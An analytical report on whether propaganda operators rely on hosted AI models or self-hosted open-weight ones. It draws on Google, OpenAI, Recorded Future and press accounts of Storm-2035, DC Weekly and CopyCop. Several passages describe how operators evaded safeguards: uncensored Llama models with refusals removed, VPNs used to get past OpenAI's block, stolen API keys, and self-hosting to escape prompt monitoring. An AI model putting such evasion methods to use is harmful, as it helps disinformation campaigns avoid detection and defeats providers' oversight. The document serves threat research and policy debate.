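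In November 2025, Google reported the first malware to query a language model during live operations. In May 2026, it reported the first exploit for an unknown software flaw that it believed was developed with AI. In November 2026, it reported the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish, which Otto (2026) describes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Influence operators changed more slowly than hackers. They moved from headlines and logos in 2024 to realistic portraits and suspected voice clones in 2026, and as of September Google had not seen them successfully hand over a live conversation to a machine.

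## Which AI tools influence operators rely on

Google and OpenAI keep finding propagandists among the users of Gemini and ChatGPT, but a provider can't tell from its logs how many influence operators work without its models. Some people nonetheless infer from these findings that operators rely on hosted commercial models and that open-weight models therefore add little to influence operations.

### What a count of Gemini users can show

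In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counted fifteen influence groups using Gemini. Google can't see prompts sent to models that groups run on their own servers, such as Llama 3, so the count doesn't show how many groups, if any, were self-hosting.

| Self-hosting groups (hypothetical) | Groups GTIG counts on Gemini | Gemini groups as a share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|
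| 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 50 | 15 | 23% |

Google's count is the same in every row, so it isn't evidence for one row over another. It does show that these groups used a hosted American model even though Google could read their prompts.

The table also simplifies by assuming that each group uses one kind of model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more and more of the actors the company disrupted seemed to use several. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts for other developers' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts, but the videos would have been made elsewhere.

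Google said it was unclear why Russian hacking groups used Gemini so little, and offered three possible explanations. The groups may have used Russian-made tools or self-hosted models, which would give them full control. They may have preferred other Western models. Or they may have avoided Western platforms to escape monitoring. Wanting to escape monitoring would explain why a group hosted its own model, but not why it switched to ChatGPT, since OpenAI can read prompts just as Google can.

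Google thought Russian influence groups' questions about AI might reflect an interest in building systems on infrastructure they control. The groups had asked about tools for making chatbots and software for working with language models. But they had also asked about subscription plans and API details for online services, as a customer of a hosted model might. Google did not report that any of these groups had built its own system.

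### Storm-2035 returned to ChatGPT

Investigators learn more from individual cases when they can follow an operator over time. For example, Storm-2035, the Iranian operation behind Nio Thinker, returned to using ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed its activity.

OpenAI first banned Storm-2035's accounts in August 2024, using leads from a report Microsoft had published the week before. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators had used ChatGPT to generate long articles for five websites and short comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. They made some of the comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other people's posts. Meta later confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

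This identification is strong because OpenAI had evidence from both the accounts on its own services and the published material. It knew less about the pictures. Its investigators ran two of them through a detector for OpenAI's image generator and learned only that OpenAI's services had not made them.

The operators had returned by June 2025, and OpenAI banned them again. They wrote prompts in Persian and asked for about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. They also seemed more careful to keep different kinds of work separate. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). The group had kept using hosted models after the first ban, at least for this part of its work.

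### DC Weekly and the move to a private server

DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet, used an OpenAI model when it began publishing AI-rewritten articles. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators mostly copied stories from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site. They then switched to AI rewrites of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article posted on the day of the switch included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

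The researchers could therefore compare the same site before and after it adopted AI. Its daily output was 2.4 times higher afterwards than in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as new staff.

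The operators also had the model score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite. The researchers found that the site's content became more diverse. They used a topic model, a statistical method that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Entropy measures the mix of topics within each article, so the rise is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

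The researchers tested persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI rewrites, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI had helped the operators publish more without making the articles noticeably worse, though a survey can't measure how many people would have found them on their own.

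The operators later lost easy access to Western AI. In an October 2024 story reprinted by the Sun Journal, The Washington Post reported on more than 150 Russian documents supplied by a European intelligence service. The documents tied DC Weekly and dozens of similar sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. In spring 2024 the sites began to have trouble using Western AI systems, and Dougan asked for money to build a server that could generate its own content. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped fund him, and the server was running by the summer. Dougan denied running the sites or receiving the money.

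The US government gave a similar account of the server when it imposed sanctions in December 2024. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, a Moscow institute built it to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its work. The GRU helped pay the rent for the apartment that housed the server.

Dougan's sites are part of a network that the security firm Recorded Future calls CopyCop and considers the same as Storm-1516. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the firm's analysts judged it "very likely" that the network used self-hosted, uncensored models, which they traced to Llama 3. Uncensored models have been altered to refuse fewer requests.

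The analysts had several pieces of evidence for self-hosting. They found that a domain tied to Dougan had a login page for software that people often use to chat with self-hosted models. In an interview with French television, he showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models locally. He had also spoken about an uncensored version of Llama at a Moscow event.

The evidence for the exact version is weaker. A leftover message in one article gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, but Recorded Future lists March 2023 for the closest Llama model. Models often get such dates slightly wrong. The firm named two candidates because they were the most popular uncensored versions.

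### What self-hosting did for CopyCop

CopyCop grew quickly after the move. By mid-September 2025, Recorded Future had counted more than 300 new websites that year, and the network had started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. But most of the American sites were filler. Only six of the 35 that the analysts identified had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media.

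Recorded Future thought the altered model probably made the operators' work harder, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. Some articles included clarification requests generated by the model. But DC Weekly had published similar stray output when it used OpenAI's model, so careless editing at least partly explains them.

It is also unclear whether the server enlarged the audience. The Post reported that the network's reach rose from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million in October. These figures, from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, appear to be running totals since September 2023. If so, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and about 5.3 million a month afterwards, a modest rise for the months before a presidential election.

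The network's widely seen stories still relied heavily on videos and influencers, while the AI-written articles mainly made the websites look like working news outlets.

### Open weights without self-hosting

Even when researchers can name a model, they may not know where it ran. In 2025, Reset Tech and CheckFirst, which study online influence campaigns, linked some of Operation Overload's images to Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The company publishes the weights of some versions and offers others only as a hosted service, so the link to Flux doesn't show whether the operators downloaded the weights or used a hosted service.

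Russian military hackers wrote malware that queried Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through a hosting service instead of running it on their own machines.

### Hosted models in 2026

In February 2026, Google wrote that "threat actors struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. Google gave the example of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that the toolkit ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

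This finding is limited evidence about propaganda because GTIG was describing underground forums where people trade hacking tools, not influence groups. Developing a model is also much harder than downloading one, and Dougan could start with models that other people had already trained and uncensored.

OpenAI's reports are more relevant because they directly address influence operations. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a Chinese network that used ChatGPT to campaign against American data centres. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* quoted a comment that it was ironic for Chinese operators to choose American AI over Chinese models. The operators may have used Chinese models too, and OpenAI would not have seen those prompts. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that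 it had banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Two more campaigns followed in October, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that their operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators had to get around a block to use ChatGPT.

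The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees wrote much of its published research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI saw signs of a link to a successor of Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. In its first study, Google had found actors from his former organisations using Gemini.

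The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and pitches written under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though OpenAI did not report how many people read the articles. The campaign's AI-generated social media comments attracted little attention.

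OpenAI concluded that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI doesn't solve operators' main problem, distribution.

### Why an operator would choose one or the other

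Hosted models are easier to start with because an operator needs only a browser and perhaps a VPN, whereas self-hosting takes suitable hardware and someone who can maintain it. Dougan had technical experience and GRU money. Self-hosting can become cheaper at high volume, because each extra article costs little more than the electricity used to generate it, while providers usually charge software developers by the amount of text.

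Google has described a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. A buyer can use a commercial model at the victim's expense, and the activity appears to the provider under the victim's account.

The best hosted models also write better than small models such as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Recorded Future suspects Dougan used. Better writing matters most when an operator has to get a long article past an editor, and less for filler on a fake news site. Even the OpenAI model that DC Weekly used in 2023 was good enough for filler.

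Avoiding refusals is a reason to use an altered open-weight model, but perhaps a minor one, because refusals hardly matter for the ordinary writing and translation that influence operators mostly want. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compared unaltered and altered models on deliberately unsafe requests, including some for election disinformation. The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered ones with substantially more.

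Dougan complained publicly about political slant in AI models. At the Moscow event in January 2025, he said there were no very good models for spreading Russian news and described asking the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train on. But notes left on DC Weekly show that the site's model had already followed instructions to be cynical about NATO and favourable to Donald Trump.

Avoiding exposure is a stronger reason to self-host. Clint Watts, the head of MTAC, told the Post that Dougan knew he was less likely to be caught or cut off if he produced more in-house. By contrast, the Russian operators in OpenAI's October report had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI's investigators an account of their campaigns.

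CopyCop had already begun to avoid some Western services. Recorded Future (2024) found that CopyCop's sites counted visitors with Matomo, an open-source tool, and that the operation had set up its own video platform. These steps did not keep Dougan hidden, because investigators also had leaked documents, website records and his own interviews.

The risk of a ban probably matters most to operators who automate their work. Storm-2035 wanted a dozen tweets at a time, which it could request from a new account after a ban. A network that fills hundreds of websites needs steady access, because losing an account could stop all of them at once.

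### The dispute over open-weight models

One argument that open-weight models add little to influence operations is that some operators kept using hosted models despite good reasons to leave. Storm-2035 returned after a public ban, Russian operators used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block, and Chinese operators used ChatGPT although Chinese companies publish capable models of their own. CopyCop, which later moved to its own server, had already used AI to increase its output. Its largest audiences came from videos and influencers, and the available view counts show no large jump after the move.

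People who think open-weight models matter can argue that CopyCop is the more important case. Researchers and intelligence officials told the Post that Dougan's network had become the most potent source of Russian fake news aimed at American voters. Western AI services had become hard for the network to use, and a downloadable model let it continue and expand without a provider that could read its prompts or close its account. Investigators were also unusually lucky to learn about the server, since Dougan's sponsors lost control of their documents and he liked to talk about his work. A more discreet operator could be doing the same without appearing in any company's report.

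The two sides are partly measuring different things. The evidence for a larger audience is weak, but the evidence that self-hosting protected CopyCop from being cut off is fairly strong. How much that protection mattered depends on what Dougan would have done without Llama 3. He might have bought stolen API keys or used a Russian model, in which case open weights saved him some trouble. But if those had been unreliable, his network might have had to publish much less in the months before the 2024 election.
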